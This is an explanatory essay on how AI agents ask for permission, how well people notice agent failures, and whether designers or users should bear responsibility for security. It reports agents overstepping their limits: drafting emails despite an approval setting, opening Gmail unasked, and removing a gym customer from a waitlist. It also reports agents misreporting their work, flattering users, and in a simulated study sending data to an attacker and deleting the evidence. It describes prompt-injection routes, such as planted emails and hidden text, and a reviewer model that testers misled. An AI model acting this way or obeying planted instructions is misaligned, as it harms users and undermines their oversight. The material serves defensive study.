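The choice between code and a second model matters most at the last step, because ordinary code applies the rule the same way every time, like the email server that refuses to send for an agent with read-only access. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, a model writes a rule for each task, and code checks every action against it. When writing the rule, the model sees only the user's request and material that outsiders can't easily alter. If a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rule allows messages with "urgent" in the subject line from the user to work addresses, and forbids deleting anything.

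The two researchers tried this on 20 office tasks with invented files and mailboxes. The agent completed 14 on average with no rules and 12 with a fresh rule for each task. With a fixed rule against changing anything, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion, it completed about 12, but the rule did not stop it from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward messages about security flaws. The task-specific rules blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out what urgent emails requested. This was a small early test with a model that is now old, but Google Cloud has since adopted the design in its agent platform for businesses, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

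Code also applies rules literally. The rule about urgent emails would block a reply headed "Server down," and a model can't write a rule in advance that covers "do what my manager's email asks" if it isn't allowed to read the email.

A second model can handle both cases because it judges whether the action fits what the user wanted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and the agent had to stop and ask about only three of those seven. But the reviewer missed about a tenth of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and testers found ways to mislead it. The OpenAI team does not expect such reviewers ever to offer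 firm guarantees.

### What 21 proposals and five products offered

Michael and Roesner of the University of Washington reviewed 21 systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 and found three recurring aims: little work for the user, rules in a precise formal language, and enforcement that always gives the same result. Roughly half the systems pursued each aim, but none fully met all three. Since several achieve two, the researchers think a system could technically achieve all three.

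Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This is an odd gap, since the systems are meant to follow users' wishes, which can change. Only one system treated the agent's provider as a possible threat.

The researchers also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, using the models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. They connected test accounts or folders, gave each agent tasks under different settings, and then tried to withdraw its access.

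| Product | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that had a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (a remote browser) | Had no permission settings for the browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude, chatbot | Sometimes created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval" |
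| Claude Cowork, for office tasks | Asked first, but old sessions kept access to folders and the user could not withdraw it in the app |
| Codex | Offered an automatic reviewer, off by default, for all tools in a session or none |

The products tended either to interrupt users constantly or to leave decisions to a model that users could barely see or control. An unwanted draft does little harm in itself, but the person who chose "Needs approval" had good reason to expect to be asked. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times before and after reporting it to Anthropic in July. They could not see inside the products, so they partly inferred what made each decision.

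Both companies have since changed their settings. In late October, Anthropic began making automatic review the default in most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a tool set to "Needs approval" now prompts the user in Manual mode, runs in Auto mode unless an automated check flags the action, and runs unchecked in Skip mode. The documentation now describes much the same behavior that surprised the researchers, but a user who reads only the label could still misunderstand the setting. A newer setting, "Always ask," should prompt the user in every mode, but not all users have it yet.

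ChatGPT users can now approve some actions in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Not every account offers all four, and dots have their own rules, which a later section covers. Some people want finer control than these levels give. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user tired of confirming the same harmless edits asked for permission limited to chosen pages or to the next 30 minutes.

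Another way to reduce interruptions is for the agent to ask the user to approve a plan for the whole job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down for their quality and not their safety. Still, the figures suggest that people will use judgment when a question seems worth their time. A later section covers experiments on how carefully people answer single prompts.

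Claude's browser extension has offered this kind of approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older side panel shows a plan for the user to approve, which names the websites Claude will visit, and Claude asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel no longer shows a plan.

### Sending the passport scan

Suppose Ruth does open the folder and tells her agent to send the travel agency what it needs for the tour. The agent finds the agency's last email, writes a short reply and attaches the scan.

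With an approval prompt, the agent stops before sending the email. Ruth sees the proposed email and can allow it once or refuse. She knows the agency and that the trip is still on, and she can notice if the agent has also attached her tax return. This works only if the prompt shows the full address and the attachment, and Ruth looks at them.

A standing rule lets her decide in advance. She might allow the agent to send that one file to the agency's address until the tour begins. Code can enforce this rule exactly, and she doesn't need to be at her phone. But the menus in ChatGPT and Claude don't offer anything so narrow. If she settles for "Always allow" on the tool that sends email, she approves every recipient and attachment. Even a careful rule may stay in force after it has served its purpose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026)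 cites a test with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case could fail to suit a later one.

An automatic reviewer compares the email with Ruth's request and will probably let it through, since she asked for it. She sees nothing unless the reviewer flags the email. The three checks give different results when circumstances change.

| Situation | Approval prompt | Narrow rule in code | Automatic reviewer |
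|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email supplies a look-alike address | Stops it if Ruth reads the address | Stops it | Probably stops it |
| The agency writes from a new, genuine address | Ruth can phone to check | Stops it needlessly | Could go either way |
| Ruth has canceled the tour by phone | Ruth refuses | Sends it, unless she deleted the rule | Probably sends it |

Anthropic advises people to supervise closely, or switch back to manual approval, when money, important files or messages in their name are involved. Ruth could let Claude read and draft freely and set the tool that sends email to "Always ask." But that setting covers only the email tool, and Claude can also share files from Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. If her passport scan is in Drive, she needs the same setting for the tool that shares files, because a link would also give the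 recipient the scan.

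## The case for making designers responsible

To protect one passport scan, Ruth has to know which of her agent's tools could share it and what each of their settings does. The agent's designers could have known all this before she installed it. Many security researchers conclude that the designers should be mainly responsible for keeping the scan safe, and that a product is badly designed if it is safe only when users are careful.

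### Why people wrote their passwords down

The classic evidence for this view concerns passwords. In the 1990s, security departments tended to blame weak passwords on careless employees. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) asked employees themselves through a web questionnaire and interviews. They received 139 questionnaire responses, about half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company.

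Half of the respondents admitted writing passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Many had several passwords to remember and had to keep changing them. One employee said he wrote his down because the company made him change it every month. Others kept the same word and changed the number at the end, then mixed up the versions and wrote those down too. The rule was meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but it led employees to write their passwords on sticky notes.

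Ignorance also played a part. One employee thought a wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger would hardly guess it, not knowing that attackers used programs that tried whole dictionaries of words and names. Security departments told staff little about this because they believed secrecy made the system safer. When people then broke the rules, the departments made them stricter. The stricter rules took more effort to follow, so people evaded them more.

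Adams and Sasse found that most people cared about security when they could see a reason for it. At the construction company, where the threats were obvious, people took excellent care of their own passwords. The study relied on self-reports and did not measure break-ins, so it explains why people evaded security measures better than it shows how much harm this did. Adams and Sasse wanted departments to explain the threats to users as well as design better mechanisms. Their diagnosis has been slow to spread. CS-AWARE-NEXT's *Users are not stupid* (2023) reports the usability researcher Julie Haney's view that security professionals still commonly regard users as the weakest link.

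In his 2016 essay *Security Design*, the security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and asks why plugging in a USB stick should be dangerous at all. Every few years, researchers scatter USB sticks around an office, count how many people plug one in, and recommend more training. Training people not to click on links also seems hopeless to him after two decades of teaching them to click.

Some readers of the essay objected that people must bear some responsibility because their own accounts and data are at stake. Another reader disputed the comparison to careful driving, arguing that everyone can recognize ice on a road, but people need to understand the technology to recognize a suspicious link. Agents make threats even harder to recognize, because the dangerous instruction may be in white text on a page that the user never opens.

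### Secure by design

Several governments have also officially advised this since 2023. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide for software manufacturers, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 12 other countries. The guide defines a product as secure by design if its maker built it to give reasonable protection against attackers. It is secure by default if it is also safe as delivered, without changes to the settings or an extra charge. The guide compares this to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

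CISA and its partners criticize hardening guides, the instructions some companies publish for making a product safer after purchase. These are often hard to find, and some require considerable expertise. After a break-in, manufacturers sometimes explain that the customer had not switched on a certain feature. The agencies want them to consider turning that feature on by default. In an article about the agencies' own guide, CISA staff wrote that safety should not depend on whether customers can afford extra products or follow complex instructions. The agencies' guide covers AI explicitly, but its recommendations are voluntary.

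ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode shows how demanding this standard is. If an attacker stole someone's data through a request that the mode would have blocked, the agencies would ask why it was off. OpenAI has a serious answer, which is that the mode removes functions people want.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in May 2026 by six agencies from five countries, gives organizations detailed advice on agents. It recommends that an agent stop and refer to a person when it is uncertain and log its actions by default, and that developers prevent it from changing its own privileges. In August, ABC News reported that an Australian's AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals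 to keep agents to low-risk tasks, limit their access, and review, approve and monitor what they do. This advice is sensible for now, but it is a short hardening guide.

### When to leave a decision to the user

Designers can't take every decision away from people, so they need a way to choose which ones to take. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Cranor recommends that designers first try to remove people from security decisions through automation or good defaults. Early antivirus programs, for example, asked the user what to do about every virus, but later ones repaired or quarantined the infected file without asking. Cranor recommends making any remaining tasks easy and teaching people how to do them. She expects most systems to need a combination of all three approaches in practice.

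The framework's four steps also work for an agent. Suppose Ruth's brother Paul asks his agentic browser whether his old landlord has returned his $900 deposit. The agent could find out by opening his bank's website, where Paul is still logged in.

The first step is to list every point where safety depends on Paul. He has to realize that the agent can use his bank login, decide whether it should, and notice if it does anything in the account beyond its task.

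In the second step, the designer looks for decisions to automate. Cranor's test is whether users have knowledge that would let them decide better than an automatic process or default could. Paul knows that he wants the answer, and he has already said so. He probably knows less than the designer about what an open bank page exposes. Some banks display a message with each incoming payment, for instance, so a stranger might send him one cent along with a planted instruction. The designer has several options:

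| What the designer builds | What Paul still has to do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open bank websites | Look for the deposit himself | No help with banking at all |
| The agent can read the bank page, but the browser blocks payments, and blocks email and other websites until the task ends | Nothing, unless he wants to pay someone | Fails on jobs that combine bank data with other sites |
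| The agent asks before it opens the page | Notice, understand and answer the question | Depends on his attention that day |
| A help page tells users to log out of their bank first | Find the advice and remember it every time | Protects few people |

The second design looks best here because Paul gets his answer without having to make a security decision. But the browser has to recognize which buttons move money, which may be difficult on an unfamiliar site.

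Paul will sometimes want to make a payment, and the system will have to ask him to approve it. The third step is to work out how that request could fail. He might not notice it, understand it, believe it matters or know what to do. Cranor applied this checklist to browser warnings about fraudulent websites. Internet Explorer had a mild warning that disappeared if the user started typing, and many people never saw it. Others misread a warning as a temporary fault and kept clicking the link in the fraudulent email. One person saw that the browser still offered a way through to the site and "figured it couldn't be that bad." Paul could easily reason the same way about a button marked "Allow."

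The fourth step is to reduce these failures, perhaps by showing the payee and amount in a prompt that looks different from routine ones. If people still make too many mistakes, the designer can go back to the second step, since even imperfect automation may make fewer.

### What overseeing an agent does to people

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, the organizations that deploy agents, and users should share the work of overseeing agents, but that it now falls "almost entirely on users." Companies tell people to review and double-check what an agent does but give them few ways to do it well.

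They also argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. This extends what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails. If Paul's agent handles 200 invoices correctly, he will probably stop opening them, and by the time it gets one wrong, he may have forgotten what the plumber usually charges.

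The decline in users' skills could reinforce itself. If a company trains its model to treat approvals as a sign of success, the model would learn from tired users' approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their evidence that skills decline comes largely from older kinds of automation, early studies of people using AI and programmers' own accounts, so the size of the decline with household agents is uncertain.

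They want developers to add some deliberate friction, for example by having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or by planting known errors to check whether anyone catches them. Employers would add breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI. Paul has no employer at home to do this, so he depends even more on the developer.

Mitchell and colleagues, unlike Cranor, are wary of taking people out of the loop, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do wrong. But they would also save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment and let software check the rest, so the two approaches are fairly close in practice.

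### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

If a million users of an agent each take ten minutes to find and understand a safer setting, they spend about 167,000 hours in total, or more than 80 years of full-time work. The company could make that setting the default with a small fraction of the effort, and would also protect the people who would never have found it. CISA and its partners similarly argue that relying on hardening guides doesn't scale, while investments by a few manufacturers do. A later section covers Cormac Herley's calculation of the burden that security advice places on the people who follow it.

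Designers also know more than users about how agents fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures described on Reddit into 23 types and asked 73 experienced users about them. The users considered the most severe types the hardest to notice. Those who had never experienced a type of failure also rated it as harder to notice than those who had. The study collected opinions and did not test what people catch, and much of the Reddit material concerned programming. Still, the ratings suggest that people are least prepared for a failure the first time it happens to them, while a company can learn from the failures of thousands of users.

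Companies may lack a reason to protect users. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 per user per year and prevents an average loss of $5. If users bear the losses, the company saves $1 per user by leaving the safeguard out, and customers can't easily tell that it is missing. If the company bears the losses, it will add the safeguard and perhaps raise its price by $1, which leaves the average user $4 better off. But users with almost nothing in their accounts would pay for protection they hardly need.

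*Delegation Rights* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk. The paper would make the agent's provider responsible when an agent exceeds its task or ignores a withdrawn permission. Users would answer for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper's economic model does not prove that this division is the best one. European law has moved in this direction. The EU has revised its rules on defective products so that an AI system counts as a product and the company providing it as the manufacturer, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes. A later section covers who bears a loss in practice.

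There is also an ethical argument for holding the company responsible, since it chose how the agent works and profits from it, while the user may have agreed to little more than a setup screen. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that one permissions prompt at setup does little when an agent keeps acting over time, and proposes a standard of care requiring developers to build in further confirmations and usable logs. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that the agent, standing in for its designer, must protect the user from harm, but that the user is ultimately responsible for choosing to use it.

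Protection that depends on the user's effort also favors people with time, money and technical friends, and it leaves bystanders unprotected when the user makes no effort. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had not chosen the agent, its settings or the person using it.

### Values, usefulness and false confidence

Designers don't know what each customer values, as Ruth's passport scan showed. Cranor accepts that people may judge better when a decision depends on context. But many decisions now left to users don't depend on their values. Hardly anyone wants a stranger's email to redirect their bank letters, or an agent to keep access to a folder after they revoke it. Designers can settle those matters for everyone and still ask users about choices like Ruth's.

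Designers' own interests pose a harder problem. Meta, for example, trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, unless they opt out. Making companies responsible for defaults therefore requires someone outside the company to check them. CISA and its partners ask manufacturers to publish data on how well their security settings work in practice, which would help, but only if the companies agree.

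Strict defaults can also make an agent useless, like the one in Tsai and Bagdasarian's test that was not allowed to change anything. Schneier argues that security and usability don't have to conflict, and gives the example of opening a Word file in Google Docs, which keeps any malicious code in it off the user's computer. This works because engineers know how to isolate the file. They have no equally reliable way to separate a planted instruction from the rest of an email, so some conflict between security and usability remains for now.

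Adams and Sasse's findings suggest that people may work around a default that is too strict. A customer whose agent refuses to open the bank page, for example, may give the password to a less careful agent. A good default therefore has to be one that most people will keep. CISA and its partners would let customers loosen the default if the product makes the added risk clear to them.

Finally, people may take more risks when they feel protected, an effect economists have debated since the 1970s over seatbelts. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of a theft, but users feel safe enough to connect accounts holding three times as much money. If a thief could take all of it, the expected loss rises by half. Users might still accept that risk in exchange for more help from the agent, but only if they understood it. A hard spending limit avoids the problem because it caps the loss however careless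 the user becomes.

Teaching people to judge risk may also help. MITRE (2012), a US research organization, cites English school inspectors who found that pupils did best when teachers helped them from an early age to assess the risks of websites. Those pupils gradually learned to behave safely without supervision. The inspectors were describing good practice, not running an experiment, and the teachers had years to build up the skill. An adult who connects an agent one evening has had no such preparation. Designers should at least tell users plainly what the safeguards do not cover, because someone who thinks the agent is safe with everything has no reason to keep it out of their main mailbox.

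## Can people judge what an agent might do to them?

Ruth divided her mailbox because she could imagine a stranger's email influencing what her agent did. Someone who imagined only a thief guessing passwords would choose a longer one and connect the agent to the whole mailbox. People who approve an agent's actions one at a time also need some idea of what to look for. Users will turn off even a good default setting once they see no point in it.

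### Folk models of viruses and hackers

A folk model is an ordinary person's account of how a threat works, which guides behavior whether or not it is accurate. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers, from interviews with 33 people about the dangers to their home computers and how they dealt with those dangers. It also showed how people used these models to justify ignoring expert advice.

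Some people knew only that viruses were bad, which gave them little basis for choosing among precautions. Others thought viruses were badly written software that harmed only those who installed it, so they saw no need for antivirus programs if they downloaded carefully. People who thought that pranksters spread viruses through disreputable websites relied on avoiding those sites. A fourth group believed that criminals used viruses to steal information quietly. That belief is closer to the truth, but it gives people little reason to keep backups, since a thief who wants to go unnoticed won't delete anything.

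Some people thought hackers were young show-offs who vandalize computers, or burglars who search them for financial details. Others thought hackers pursued only the rich and important, or worked for criminals and stole large databases from companies. Someone who held either of the last two beliefs could justify skipping almost every precaution, because an ordinary person's computer would not be worth attacking.

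Wash used these gaps to explain why botnets are so hard to eliminate. A botnet is a network of hijacked home computers that criminals use to attack other people. The owner of a hijacked computer may lose nothing and notice nothing wrong. Someone who expects hackers to steal from them has no reason to look for one who only wants to use their computer.

Prompt injection fits these models just as badly. A sentence that an attacker plants on a web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't choose a victim, and being unimportant doesn't protect a user. The attack also doesn't require the attacker to break in or the user to install anything.

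People's understanding of AI also has gaps. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites earlier research in which some people assumed chatbots worked like search engines, and many had mistaken expectations of what deleting their data would do. In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025) about agents that operate a screen, participants were unsure what happened to their data, and one thought people would probably rely on the company's reputation. A company's reputation may help people judge how it handles data, but it is little help in judging who wrote an email the agent is reading.

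Ordinary users may not need an expert's understanding to protect themselves. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security* (2011), Wash and Rader argued that even a technically wrong mental model can lead to good decisions. They later surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users for *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015) and found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report protecting themselves. Vague unease doesn't seem to help much, though the survey doesn't show that firmer beliefs would have made these people more careful.

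Users might find it useful to think of an agent as a new temp who believes any official-looking letter. The comparison is inaccurate, but someone who thinks this way will hesitate to give the agent their main bank card. It also misses that an agent may fall for the same sentence again tomorrow, when a temp who had been tricked once would probably be warier.

### Nine tasks with a corrupted agent

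People who understand a danger in general may still miss it while working. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 303 adults recruited through a paid research website. The participants were more experienced than typical beginners. About half used language models every day, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 89% had at least a bachelor's degree. Before the test, three quarters said they often checked what AI produced.

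Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, using a simulated agent that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers arranged for something to go wrong in every task.

| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität," following hidden text in a job ad |
| Choose the best job candidate | Favored a candidate whose résumé contained hidden instructions |
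| Write a medical report | Reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Misjudged it because of a planted comment |
| Research a question online | Stopped searching and invented its citations |
| Suggest a software library | Recommended a malicious look-alike |
| Book a medical appointment, then a flight | Mentioned the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
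| Answer email | Sent personal details to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare ways to travel | Added $10 to one company's fare |

The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "unsure" answers as noticing, which makes the results look better. Each participant saw one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious.

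| Warning | Noticed something | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start (the basic test) | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer, 2.7% in the basic test and 17.2% with the alert, could explain what was wrong. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it matches their figures only as a share of completed tasks (47 of 549). They count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks, but most of the attacks still succeeded.

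The alert roughly tripled the rate at which participants noticed attacks, but the researchers already knew where each attack was, while a company would first have to detect it. Even with the alert, participants missed three quarters of the attacks. It helped most when the output was easy to check. The rate rose from 6% to 40% with cover letters and from 10% to 50% with online research, but only from 9% to 15% with email. About 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people. Some who missed an attack found the warnings reassuring, and one technical professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety."

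Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else with all three warnings. In the task about choosing a software library, none of them noticed the attack in the basic test, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work and take for granted that it reached its answer honestly. That is plausible, but the overall gap is small enough to be chance, and technical people were more likely to get the programming tasks, so it is safer to conclude only that their expertise didn't help. People who were sure they could spot problems noticed no more than those who were less sure.

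A simulation like this can show what people miss when an attack does happen, which nobody could ethically test on participants' own bank accounts. It doesn't measure how often attacks happen or succeed against current products, and the researchers chose attacks that worked almost every time on GPT-4o. The study also had no task in which the agent behaved properly, so it is unclear how many people would have called an agent's work questionable when nothing was wrong.

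The participants handled strangers' documents and had nothing of their own at stake. Ruth knows how her sister writes emails and might notice an odd reply that a participant would miss. But someone who has used an agent without trouble for six months may look less closely than someone paid to use it for 40 minutes. Some of the attacks were also nearly invisible. If an agent deletes an email it should not have sent, even an attentive user has very little to notice.

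### Ranking tasks by risk

People do better when they only have to say which tasks are dangerous. Li's participants noticed the false medical report only 7.3% of the time, but they rated it the most serious of the nine problems, at 4.33 out of 5, after the question told them about the manipulation. Judging a danger that someone has already described is roughly what people do when they use a threat model.

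In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of delegating to agents. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, then rated each task from 1 to 5.

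| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The same students who let the agent search files freely wanted it to stop before sending an email. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One of them had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to check it. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when a user thinks the agent did the work well but wishes it had asked permission first. A milder case came up in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

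The researchers suspect that the email stood out because the students couldn't take it back and another person would see it. Checking the assignment mattered more for their grades, but the agent only pointed to a file, which they could look at before submitting. Since the two tasks differed in several ways, the study can't show which difference mattered most. The students also rated the email as less successful than the other tasks, so some of their distrust may have come from its quality. Still, the distinction is sensible, and the students drew it without any training in security.

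*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a larger and broader survey, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 possible jobs for an agent across nine areas of everyday life. Each person rated one job from each area on a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of it) to 4 (the AI should do all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51. Answers on personal finance were divided, with 17% in favor of handing over the whole job and 19% in favor of handing over none of it.

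Many respondents wanted an agent to do much of the work but leave the final decision to them, which the researchers call bounded autonomy. One would let it arrange appointments but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." This wish may be less common than the examples suggest, because only about 9% of the written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the agent did. A later section covers what happens when an agent does ask for approval.

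People worried most about privacy when tasks involved mental health or personal finance. But once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust, expected savings and other factors, people who worried more about privacy were no less willing to delegate a task. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. Trust based on months of good results can mislead people, because an agent that sorts ordinary mail perfectly may still follow a malicious instruction planted in an email.

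These rankings reflect how personal a task feels and how bad a mistake would be, but they don't reliably reflect what access the task requires. Communication came second in the survey, but an agent that handles someone's email may be able to read password resets and receive instructions from strangers. Talking to an agent about a bad week feels more private, though it may need no access to any account. The respondents were describing preferences and had no reason to think about prompt injection, but someone who used the same ranking to plan their protection would probably be too relaxed about email.

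*From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) asked people about agents that would manage their privacy for them. Several participants implicitly suggested giving the agent broad access so that it could handle "everything," but an attacker who took control of the agent would have the same access.

### Recognizing a failure and remembering one

Mittal and colleagues also examined which failures people remember. They built their list of 23 failure types from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Software sorted the posts and found 6,623 accounts of a failure. The 23 types fall into seven groups, and each has a household equivalent.

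| Kind of failure | Share of accounts | A household example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too soon | 29.0% | It searches for flights all night and uses up the month's allowance |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | It books a downtown hotel after agreeing to stay near the station |
| Misreporting what it did or can do | 17.3% | It reports canceling a subscription that is still running |
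| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It sends a complaint that the user only wanted to see in draft |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar faults | 6.8% | It approves a doubtful tax deduction because the user likes the idea |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It includes a diagnosis in an email to an employer |
| Meeting a target but missing its purpose | 1.9% | It empties the inbox by archiving unread mail |

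The shares show what people post about, not how often each failure happens. People may never post about a leak they don't notice. The list is a good guide to what an agent might do wrong on its own, but it has no separate category for attackers, so it can't replace a threat model.

In the survey that followed, the researchers first asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only about half gave a specific case, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Each person then read short scenarios for five types and said whether anything similar had happened to them. This time, each of the 23 types had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The contrast exaggerates how much people forget, because the first question asked for only one case. Even so, people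 seem to recall more failures when they read concrete examples than when they answer an open question.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that most failures are easy to repair. But people whose agents caused serious trouble may also have stopped using agents, so a survey of frequent users would miss them.

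The two groups also suggested different remedies. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing what the agent could access or do without asking. Those who had experienced one tended to suggest clearer instructions and more checking by hand. Clearer instructions may well be enough for an agent that formats a report badly, but they are weak protection against a planted email, and Li's results suggest that checking by hand would miss most such attacks.

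### Making the threat model before the agent starts

Both kinds of evidence favor planning before connecting the agent. The user can then think about possible losses without also trying to finish a job, and can still choose what the agent can access.

The first and fourth questions of the threat model ask what there is to lose and how bad it would be. Ordinary people can answer these fairly well, and they know things about their own lives that no expert does. The third question, by what route the loss could happen, is much harder. Asking Ruth to imagine every route would probably produce a hacker guessing her password and not much else. It makes more sense to show her concrete cases and ask which ones could happen with her accounts:

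- A stranger's email tells the agent to forward her letters.
- The agent carries a medical detail from one task into another.
- It reports paying a bill that is still unpaid.
- It sends a message she only meant to draft.

Nobody in the survey by Mittal and colleagues made a plan, so it is untested whether such a list leads to better protection. But the list does replace an open-ended question with one that people seem better able to answer.

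The plan should also assume that Ruth will notice very little while the agent works. Even if she spotted a quarter of all attacks, as participants did with the alert, and always in time to stop them, three quarters of the harm would still occur. But her card limit applies even if she notices nothing until the end of the month.

Checking is still useful, especially when it is quick and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Ruth can read a bank statement in a minute, for example, and the agent can't change it. The sent folder is less reliable if the agent has permission to delete mail, as the email task in Li's experiment showed.

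No list will cover everything, and the students at Virginia Tech learned that their agent would send messages without a preview only after it had sent one. Ruth can discover such behavior at little risk by giving the agent a week with a mailbox full of newsletters and no payment card. She would learn what it does without asking, which files it creates and whether its reports match what happened. She would learn almost nothing about how it responds to an attacker, so a good result is no reason to connect her main mailbox.

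## Do people follow security advice, and is it worth their effort?

Ruth's second mailbox and capped card take time to set up, and more each week to check. People ignore much advice like this. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users are rational to reject most security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. He thought security specialists, who have often blamed laziness, had overlooked the effort their advice requires.

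### A minute a day against phishing

One of Herley's examples is the advice to check a web address before typing a password. It protects against phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's or shop's website to steal logins. At first users only had to distrust addresses made of numbers. Criminals then switched to misspelled names, and later to long addresses with the real name in the wrong place. Users then had to learn which part of an address shows who owns the site, and also the exceptions, since some banks use addresses that don't contain the bank's name.

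Herley compared the time this takes with the time phishing wastes:

1. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent 10 hours sorting it out, the average user lost 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.
2. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year.
3. The checking therefore costs 365 ÷ 2.22, or about 164 times as much time as phishing does, even if it prevents every attack.

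He also put this in dollars, valuing the time of the about 180 million US adults online at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, one minute a day from each of them came to $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' lost hours.

Counting stolen money hardly changes the result. Herley estimated US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which a person on the minimum wage earns in less than three minutes. Banks also refunded most victims, so the user's own loss could be close to zero.

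The minute a day and the 10 hours are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Checking for ten seconds a day would still take 27 times as long as the clean-up.

Herley's general rule is that advice is worth following only if its cost is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a person's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Advisers tend to ask only whether a precaution reduces the risk at all, which almost any precaution does. They also describe the worst case, while most users experience something near the average. Because 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year, the harm to a victim is 270 times the average across all users.

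Herley wanted advisers to give less security advice, withdraw outdated advice and say which steps matter most. He did not want people to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security advice.

### What the average leaves out

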